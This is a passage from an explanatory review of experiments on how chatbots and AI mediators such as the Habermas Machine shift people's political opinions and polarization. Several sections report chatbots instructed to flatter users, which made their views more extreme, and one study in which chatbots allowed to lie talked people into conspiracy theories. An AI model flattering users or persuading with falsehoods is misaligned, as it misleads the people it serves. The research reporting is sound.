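Suppose only one group thinks the chatbot is hostile and so moves 28% less. In the weighted-average formula from the first section, that group's *w* falls from 0.2 to 0.144. The table shows the gap that remains after both groups hear the same answer. In the last column, half of the distrustful group has also stopped asking the chatbot.

| Starting positions (second group distrustful) and answer | Gap at the start | Equal trust | 28% less persuasion | Half also stop asking |
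|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7; answer 5 | 4 | 3.20 | 3.31 | 3.46 |
| 3 and 7; answer 0 | 4 | 3.20 | 3.59 | 4.10 |
| 7 and 8; answer 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.82 |

When groups start far apart, a 28% loss slows convergence but does not reverse it. The gap widens only if the answer lies beyond the trusting group's position by more than about 2.6 times the original gap, which is impossible on this scale for groups at 3 and 7. Widening is quite possible when both groups hold nearly the same false belief, as in the bottom row. The trusting group then gives up more of the belief than the distrustful one, which creates disagreement where there was hardly any.

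DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment resembles the bottom row, because every participant began with a belief that economists reject. If two parties had started at the same point on the 0-to-4 scale and only one had read the heavy warning, they would have ended about 0.34 points apart. This is an inference from the averages, because in the actual experiment members of both parties read warnings that ChatGPT favoured their opponents.

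People who stop consulting the chatbot could matter more than people who keep asking and argue back. In the middle row, the gap grows only after half of the distrustful group has left. The warnings did make people say they were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their views, but the researchers did not measure whether they came back. They also gave each person only one warning and one conversation. Outside an experiment, people may hear the same accusation for years, and they may also use the chatbot often enough to judge it for themselves.

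## Experiments in which people discuss politics with a chatbot

Many of the political questions people bring to a chatbot have no correct answer. Someone who asks about a wealth tax or voting by mail may get facts, an argument or encouragement, depending partly on the chatbot's instructions. Researchers have tested several kinds of instruction by having people discuss an issue with a chatbot for a few minutes and comparing their stated views before and after. Most of these experiments took place in the United States.

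### Six chatbots and four deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six models that companies were offering to the public in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The study used 65 proposals on 12 topics, and each of the 4,088 American participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 (oppose) to 10 (support). Three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of the models, while the rest talked with one about travel. In the political conversations, the researchers gave the model only one instruction, which was to keep its name and company secret. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes.

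To judge whether the chatbots' influence was healthy, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with that of deliberative polls, a method James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in the 1980s. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials, question experts who disagree with one another, and discuss the issue in moderated groups. The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, which covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that deliberative polling is a fair way to change minds about it, but they do not assume that the polls reached the right answers.

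About 44% of participants said that talking to the chatbot had changed their views. These conversations tended to shift average support for a proposal in the same direction as a deliberative poll had. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some of them much more enjoyable than others.

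The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not change significantly in the chatbot conversations (+0.03 points, p = 0.71).

Both results can be true because overall support can rise by the same amount with or without convergence. Suppose Democrats average 8 on a proposal and Republicans 4. A deliberative poll that moves them to 8.2 and 4.8 raises average support by 0.5 and cuts the gap to 3.4. A chatbot that moves them to 8.5 and 4.5 raises support just as much but leaves the gap at 4. The study's results by party are consistent with both parties moving in parallel like this. When Hewitt and colleagues looked at supporters of each party separately, the shifts in opinion were still correlated with those in the polls.

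This comparison is imprecise. Judging from the p-values, the true change in the gap was probably between about −0.15 and +0.2 for the chatbots and between about −0.6 and −0.05 for the polls. The chatbots may therefore have narrowed the gap slightly, though probably not by 0.31. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis before collecting the data. Half of the topics were about chatbots, on which the parties may have disagreed little to begin with.

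There is weaker evidence that the conversations pushed individuals' opinions apart. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. But the rise was not significantly different from the change among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the same questions twice.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain why the parties stayed apart, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this. Participants in a deliberative poll also spend much longer on the issue and have to answer people who will live with the same policy, whereas someone talking privately with a chatbot has nobody to compromise with.

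### Chatbots instructed to moderate or to argue

Other researchers have asked chatbots to reduce disagreement. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, told GPT-4o to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale. In the first trial, 811 Americans gave their opinion on support for Ukraine. The scale ran from stopping all support to doing whatever it took for Ukraine to win, with keeping support at its current level as the midpoint. Walter excluded people who had already chosen the midpoint. For everyone else, the chatbot had the person's answer and a set of fact-checked arguments for moving people toward the middle from either side.

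After six minutes of conversation, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative had fallen from 1.86 points to 1.58. This 15% reduction corresponds to a *w* of 0.15 in the weighted-average formula from the first section. Most people did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again, using a different account name and page design so that they would not connect the two surveys. Those who had talked with the moderating chatbot were still closer to the midpoint than the comparison group.

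The comparison group talked with a chatbot that Walter calls neutral. But it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so the trial compares a moderating chatbot with a flattering one. If flattery had driven people apart, the moderating chatbot would look more effective than it was. The gap in the comparison group did not change, which suggests that flattery did not seriously distort the result.

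The first trial is the clearest case of a chatbot bringing people's views closer together, but Walter chose the position they converged on. Someone who thinks aid to Ukraine is far too low, or a waste of money, has no particular reason to accept the current level as a fair compromise.

Walter's second trial suggests that conversation may not be necessary to moderate people's opinions. In August 2025, people with opinions on cutting immigration received the same set of arguments from GPT-4o, a human stranger who could earn $1 for changing their mind, or a page of text. Average distance from the midpoint fell significantly among those who talked with the chatbot (p = 0.016) or read the text (p < 0.001), but not among those who talked with a person (p = 0.143). The three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Walter had again excluded people at the midpoint, so regression to the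 mean would have produced some moderation even without the arguments, and the trial had no control group to show how much.

Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants gave their opinions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A comparison group chatted about firefighters instead.

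Opinions became less extreme whether the chatbot was blunt or a good listener. The differences from the firefighter group were 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations (*d*). The evidence comes from pooling the two experiments, because the first alone found no significant difference in opinions.

The chatbot's manner did affect how people felt about those who disagreed with them. Participants who talked with the listening version felt warmer toward such people than the firefighter group did (*d* = 0.23 on a feeling thermometer) and much warmer than those who talked with the blunt version (*d* = 0.55). Hruschka and Appel measured all of this immediately after the chat, so their experiments cannot show whether the effect lasted.

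The side the chatbot takes also matters. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue about subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most debated with GPT-5.1, and a few wrote essays instead. Some argued for their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others played devil's advocate while the chatbot defended their real view. With the chatbot, people moved further toward the other side when they argued for their own view than when they played devil's advocate (*d* = 0.20), and their ratings of allies and opponents also moved closer together (*d* = 0.21). Experiments in classrooms, by contrast, had suggested that playing devil's advocate opens people's minds.

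This is probably because the chatbot argued eloquently for what the devil's advocates already believed. When participants returned after 14 days, the improvement in feelings had gone. But the second session was about a new issue, so participants might still have felt warmer toward their opponents on the first one.

### Chatbots that play a Democrat or a Republican

In two experiments, the chatbot spoke as a supporter of a political party. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the conversation partner was always GPT-4.1. It spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. The 1,983 participants rated their warmth toward both parties on feeling thermometers, and the researchers subtracted the rating for the other party from the rating for the participant's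 own.

The difference in warmth was smallest when the chatbot took an unexpected position. Compared with people who had met a member of their own party who agreed with them, it was 5.3 points smaller among those who had met a member of the other party who agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among those who had met a member of their own party who disagreed. The second reduction came mainly from people cooling toward their own party, so it is not clearly an improvement. Participants' opinions on the issue did not change, and at least four weeks later nearly all the effects had disappeared.

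In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had chatbots answer as a typical member of the opposing party. Part of the appeal is that people are more willing to talk with a chatbot than with a human opponent. In one of the five studies, participants chose between talking with an opponent for three minutes and contemplating their own death for some time. On average, they would accept 9.7 minutes of contemplating death to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a chatbot.

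The conversations worked partly by correcting mistaken beliefs about the other side. Democrats had assumed that the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately favoured it. The Republican played by the chatbot was more extreme than real Republicans but less extreme than Democrats had imagined, so the conversations still made their beliefs more accurate. In the largest study, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth toward Republicans by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. A week later the effect was about one point and no longer statistically significant.

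Behaviour also changed slightly. Of the participants who had discussed immigration with a chatbot representing the other party, 67% chose to have a real conversation with a political opponent rather than contemplate death, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Experiment | Result immediately afterwards | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its name and company secret | Hewitt and colleagues | Gap between parties +0.03 points out of 10 | No follow-up |
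| Move people to the midpoint | Walter, first trial | Gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 | Still closer to the midpoint after a month |
| Argue against the person's view | Hruschka and Appel | Opinions less extreme, *d* about 0.27 | No follow-up |
| Oppose the person's view, compared with defending it | Zhu and colleagues | Opinions moved further toward the other side, *d* = 0.20 | Improved feelings gone after 14 days |
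| Play a member of the other party who agrees | Kim and colleagues | Difference in warmth 5.3 points smaller | Gone after a month |
| Play a typical member of the other party | Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward the other party up, *d* = 0.46 | *d* = 0.05 after a week |

Only Walter found a lasting change in opinion. When researchers followed up on improvements in feelings, these had faded within weeks, as also often happens after brief conversations between people.

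### Chatbots that agree with the user

If a chatbot that argues back makes people more moderate, one that always agrees might make them more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate the person's view and another to question it, and gave a third no instructions. A comparison group talked about dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

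The validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less extreme and less certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which summarizes these experiments, reports that a chatbot without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. This is consistent with DeliberationBench, where the gap between parties did not change.

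The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Some chatbots agreed or disagreed with users without giving facts, while others gave facts. One-sided facts made opinions more extreme, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot trained not to praise its users could therefore still entrench opinions if it kept selecting facts that supported their views.

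Rathje and colleagues also found that people regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use chatbots to moderate opinion, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it favours the other side.

Conlon and Schwardmann studied an ordinary level of sycophancy and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and deciding how far to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot before making their final choice. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations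 closer together than they did without a chatbot.

Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push choices further apart. Instructing the chatbot to be even more agreeable weakened the convergence, but it did not drive people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions some things the person had not considered.

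Supporters of different political parties may not converge in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who happened to lean in different directions on a task they had just read about. Someone who has voted Republican for thirty years has probably already heard the main arguments about taxes, and has friends who expect a certain answer. However, the convergence was about as strong on subjective tasks as on those with a correct answer, so it did not come only from the chatbot working out the right answer for people.

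Outside politics, sycophantic chatbots seem to harden people's positions in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people who received such advice became more convinced they were right and less empathetic. Personal disputes resemble political ones in that each side can get its own flattering adviser, but they don't involve party loyalties.

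### Conspiracy theories

The idea that a chatbot could change firmly held beliefs comes largely from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and so would hardly respond to evidence.

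The method also works on new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about the relevant event. Talking with a chatbot reduced those beliefs more than reading a fact sheet or discussing something irrelevant. Some analyses, but not all, also found less belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

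People do not need to trust AI much for these conversations to change their beliefs. In one study in *Just the Facts* (2026), the conversations reduced belief by an estimated 8.7 points among people with low trust in generative AI and 11.9 points among those with high trust, compared with people who did not receive the treatment. The difference between these estimates could easily be due to chance. If distrust reduces persuasion only this much, chatbots could still substantially change the beliefs of a group that is suspicious of them, provided its members are willing to have the conversation.

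Chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of conversation substantially changed people's beliefs, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for them. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and trusted AI more after talking with them. The success of the 2024 experiment therefore depended on which side the researchers told the chatbot to argue.

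### Learning facts from a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are probably looking for information rather than a debate. The British study *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* tested how well chatbots inform people. Its 1,147 participants used either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). Before and after their research, they rated their belief in true and false statements on a seven-point scale.

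People became better at telling true statements from false ones after doing research with either a chatbot or a search engine, and it hardly mattered which they used. The research took 18 minutes on average with the chatbot and 20 with the search engine. Both tools also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, and the shift was similar in size for the two tools. A progressive shift after using a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot is biased. The study did not report whether people with opposing politics moved closer together.

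In a follow-up with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed. This made no detectable difference to knowledge, trust or political views. The result seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding, but the British participants were researching facts, which may give a chatbot less opportunity to flatter them. The study counted a change in extremism only when someone crossed the middle of the scale, so it would have missed a person who moved from mild to strong agreement. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones usually search the web themselves.

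### Why the instructions matter

The weighted-average formula helps explain these results. In the first section's example, with groups at 3 and 7 and a weight of 0.2, a common answer narrowed the gap from 4 to 3.2, and answers that flattered each side widened it to 4.4. A chatbot that argues for the opposing group's position, telling the first group 7 and the second group 3, narrows the gap to 2.4, a larger reduction than the common answer produces.

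Chatbots can tailor their answers to flatter users or to challenge them, so personalization can widen or narrow a disagreement. But a chatbot that challenges everyone is as inconsistent as one that flatters everyone, because it would argue against a wealth tax with a liberal and for one with a conservative. If the two users compared their conversations, both might conclude that the chatbot was biased against them.

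The formula is less accurate for chatbots that simply discuss or inform. It predicts that two groups will move closer together if they get the same answer and trust it equally, but in DeliberationBench they did not move measurably closer. The chatbots may have given each side different answers because they adapted to what people told them. Only audits of deployed chatbots can establish how often that happens to real users. Alternatively, people may treat a new argument as a reason to move in a certain direction, not as a position to move toward. If a Democrat and a Republican both learn that a policy is cheaper than they thought, each may support it a little more.

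In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, a chatbot that listened made people feel warmer toward their opponents, but it did not moderate their opinions any more than blunt argument did. A developer who wanted to reduce both hostility and extreme opinions would need a chatbot that disagrees with people politely.

### What short, paid conversations leave open

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, told them what to discuss and usually chose the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues offered $24 an hour and still discarded 27% of the completed first sessions because of quality problems. Outside an experiment, people can stop using a chatbot that annoys them, and participants often liked the more challenging chatbots less. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the validating one. Kim and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with conversations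 in which a chatbot from their own party agreed with everything they said.

How much flattery people want is less clear. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an ordinary chatbot less, and considered it less useful, when it was made more sycophantic. These results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide. In that case, companies would have little commercial reason to make chatbots more flattering or more challenging.

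Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate real changes of attitude from responses to the situation, and they treat their immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change. Walter's disguised follow-up survey guards against this problem better, but it still relies on what people said. Neither of Walter's trials had a significant effect on actions, such as copying a message to send to Congress or giving money to someone with opposing views.

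A single conversation also can't show what happens when people consult the same chatbot for years, but longer experiments are possible. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed a representative American sample for three weeks to study how agreeable chatbots affect close relationships. A similar experiment on politics would also need to let people choose their own questions and decide whether to come back, because those who most need to hear the other side may be the first to leave.

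## Experiments in which an AI mediates between people

An AI mediator takes in the views of several people who disagree and gives them all the same text, whereas a chatbot normally answers each person's political questions privately. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

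### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members, who never speak to one another. The researchers give them a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long.

A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 statements that the group might accept. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the statements, based on what that member wrote. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, using the Schulze method. This method compares statements in pairs, so two nearly identical statements do not split their supporters' votes and let a less popular one win.

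The system runs this procedure several times, and the members themselves rate and rank the winning statements. Each member then writes a private critique of the group's favourite. The models produce revised statements from the opinions, the favourite and the critiques, and the members rank these revisions too. Finally, the members choose between the original favourite and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

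Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model that is now several generations old. The researchers had trained them on opinions, statements and rankings from earlier groups. The training seems to have helped, because the system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions. Today's models might write better statements, but that would not necessarily make people more likely to change their minds.

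### Preferred statements and changed opinions

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for those statements being longer. Another 155 people from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

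The human mediators had instructions, some training and the promise of a bonus, but no professional experience. This test also left out the critiques, so neither the mediators nor the machine could revise a first attempt. A skilled mediator who talked with the members might well beat both. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

The evidence on opinions comes mainly from other groups, whose members stated their positions before and after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. For groups of five, that is the same as one person moving from the minority to the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups,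 the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but wrote no critiques and received no group statement, and their agreement did not change. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the statement from the effect of writing critiques. But views also converged in the groups that preferred the human mediator's statement, and those groups had written no critiques. A joint statement may therefore be enough to bring views closer, whether a person or an AI writes it.

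The weighted-average formula from the first section does not predict this difference. If people give some weight to what they read, four other members' opinions should pull them toward the group's average much as a joint statement does. Participants apparently gave a stranger's opinion hardly any weight, but gave more to a text presented as the view of the whole group.

### Who moved

The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. They used software that scores how strongly a text agrees or disagrees with a proposal, then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions would get the same score as the statement. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

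Members moved, on balance, toward the majority position, even though the statements moved toward the minority's. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. People may find it easier to give way once they see their objection acknowledged in a text, though the study did not test this.

More agreement within small groups does not necessarily reduce disagreement across a country. Suppose half of all groups start four to one in favour of a policy and the other half start four to one against. If every lone dissenter adopts the majority view, every group becomes unanimous, but the country remains evenly split. The gap between two parties would narrow if groups contained supporters of both and they moved toward each other. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within groups, which cannot show whether the gap between parties narrowed in this way.

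### A citizens' assembly without experts

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public to discuss an issue and recommend a policy. The researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits for such assemblies, to find 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Unlike most assemblies, this one included no expert testimony. Every group discussed the same nine questions so that the researchers could see whether opinions in separate groups shifted in the same direction.

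On five of the questions, they did:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Support passed 50% for both easier asylum and national pride, so the groups did not simply move toward one side of politics.

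The researchers also tested whether the machine's own bias explained the shifts. Groups whose statements leaned toward a proposal were not significantly more likely to move toward it (p = 0.15). But the estimate was in that direction, and the test covered only about 125 group discussions, so a modest influence remains possible.

Views on Brexit did not change. At a public event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said that the method had generally produced small but significant shifts and left views on deeply entrenched issues largely unchanged. By 2023 the British had been arguing about Brexit for years, and many thought of themselves as Leavers or Remainers. Efforts to reduce conflict between established political camps would mostly involve issues like this one.

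### Objections and replies

People can endorse the same statement without agreeing with one another. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Yet in 60% of rounds they said their view had not changed. For example, people who want opposite policies could endorse a statement that praises both secure borders and compassion for refugees.

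Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it does not fully match their own view. Their term "common ground" can mean a shared pool of information for later decisions, and people may still hold different views. That is a reasonable aim, but a group can achieve it without its members' views becoming any closer.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. The paper also discusses Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, which examines the machine's underlying idea of democracy and argues that choices about training data and vote counting favour a particular view of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation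 with LLMs* concludes that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they wrote.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who sit alone and send text to a machine are not deliberating. He thinks people learn what their opponents value, and come to respect them, through friction with each other. The study did not measure whether participants trusted or understood one another better afterwards, so its results cannot resolve his objection. They provide evidence about divisions of opinion but not about affective polarization.

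Tessler accepted at the 2025 event that the method is "minimally deliberative" and loses emotional cues and personal bonds, and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. The 2024 paper defends keeping members apart because, face to face, some people dominate and others say what they think the group wants to hear. People writing privately face less of that pressure.

The machine does not check facts either, so if the members are misinformed, their statement may be inaccurate. The researchers answer that other democratic processes share this weakness, and they recommend using the machine within a larger process that could include expert testimony.

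Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they may also have accepted them because they thought a machine must be impartial. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a letter to *Science* and warned that such trust may rest on a misunderstanding of how the system works. If one party came to see the mediator as hostile, its supporters might resist it, as people did when DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that ChatGPT favoured the other side.

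*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were responding to a description and had not seen such a system's output. Still, if sceptics are more common in one party, that party will be underrepresented in AI-mediated deliberations.

Real political conflict also involves organised factions competing for power, and an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that deliberative uses of AI tend to assume these away. A party leader who compromises may lose an election, a risk that five strangers discussing the voting age don't face. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, partly because of such conflicts of interest. They see more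 promise in using the models to strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account.

### Helping people talk to each other

Later researchers have tried to keep the human conversation that Sætra found missing. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to prepare people for a discussion, not to mediate it. Their 1,173 American participants talked by text chat in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

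Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not press them to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

The distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group then shrank during the discussion in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, it fell by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.37 after the video. The video groups used no AI and still converged two-thirds as much as the chatbot groups, so talking to other people accounted for much of the convergence. Chatbot users did not change their opinions more overall, but they changed them earlier, before the discussion began.

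Writing alone made opinions slightly more extreme than watching the video did (*d* = 0.14), perhaps because people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think. People who used the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents than people who wrote alone (*d* = 0.15).

An AI judge also rated discussions after the chatbot as better than discussions after the video (*d* = 0.31). The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The judge and the chatbot were the same model, so the judge may have given higher ratings for habits the chatbot had encouraged. But Li and colleagues compared its ratings with another model's and with human ratings of 108 messages, and found high agreement.

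Human discussion narrows some disagreements without AI. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the spread of opinion fell by more than 10% on 45% of the questions people deliberated about, compared with 14% of questions in a control group. AI mediators may mainly help by making such discussions cheaper or available to more people.

AI can also help people write to one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Americans chatted in groups for four three-minute rounds and could change groups between rounds. An AI suggested messages to some of them as they typed. Such help can make people less likely to separate into like-minded groups. This might matter more in the long run than a small change of opinion, because people who leave a mixed group stop hearing the other side.

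Lazar and Manuali describe a system called Generative Social Choice, which produces a short list of statements instead of a single one. It is designed to give every sufficiently large and like-minded group a statement that represents it. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Such a list describes a disagreement accurately but is not designed to reduce it.

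### Mapping the opinions of a whole town

Polis, an open-source platform that the Taiwanese government has often used, collects opinions from thousands of people. According to *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), participants submit comments of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's comments, but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who voted alike, then picks out the comments that won the most agreement in each group. It does this from the votes alone, without a language model, though its developers have experimented with Anthropic's Claude.

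Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, has added a language model that sorts the comments into topics and summarises where people agree. Its largest local trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes, about 131 each, on what the area should be like in 2050, according to the public report *We Asked. You answered*. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that they submitted 3,940 ideas. In Jigsaw's survey of local leaders, the average saving was 28 working days, according to Gizmodo.

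Gizmodo reports that Bowling Green residents agreed on a lot when they saw ideas without names or party labels. AI was probably not the reason. More than 2,000 people in the town used Polis in 2018, before today's chatbots existed, and *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* describes similarly broad agreement among them on subjects such as traffic, job training and local services. They also discussed immigration and LGBTQ rights, but mostly wanted to talk about things they agreed on.

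The choice of subject therefore explains part of the result, since people who disagree about abortion may still agree that they want better roads. Participants also volunteered, and they made up about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, according to PBS. A map of votes doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. It could still correct exaggerated beliefs about opponents, which might reduce hostility without reducing disagreement on any issue.

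Connor argues that such systems create "illusions of consensus". A civic association near Amsterdam stopped using Polis after one experiment because its leader could see no connection between the comments the software labelled as consensus. Each comment had won votes, but together they did not form a position anyone had discussed. Connor expects language models to make this worse by turning votes into generic statements that most people can accept.

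We the People, a national project by Jigsaw and the polling organisation Napolitan Institute, provides some support for this concern. According to the Napolitan Institute (2025), it brought together more than 2,400 Americans from every congressional district to discuss freedom and equality. They voted on propositions that AI had drawn from their conversations. One of the AI-written summaries quoted in Power 107's *AI polling* states that the law should treat all people alike. Hardly anyone in either party would object to this, but supporters and opponents of affirmative action could both cite it in support of their position.

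In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warn of a similar danger in large groups, where a system that seeks approval from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. Members could inspect each stage and so more easily notice if the system had dropped their view.

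### Whether people need to see their own words in the result

Members of a Habermas Machine group write their opinions and then read the group statements the machine drafts from them. An ordinary chatbot's answer also depends on what the user writes, but it usually includes nothing written by the user's opponents, and those opponents never see it.

One of the 2024 experiments tested how much participants' written critiques mattered. In 50 groups, 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked revised statements, some of which the machine had produced without seeing the critiques. Participants preferred the statements that used the critiques, even after the researchers accounted for length. All of them had written critiques, so the act of writing one doesn't explain this preference. They may have recognised their own points, or the critiques may have led to better statements. The experiment measured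 approval, so it doesn't show whether using the critiques also changed more opinions.

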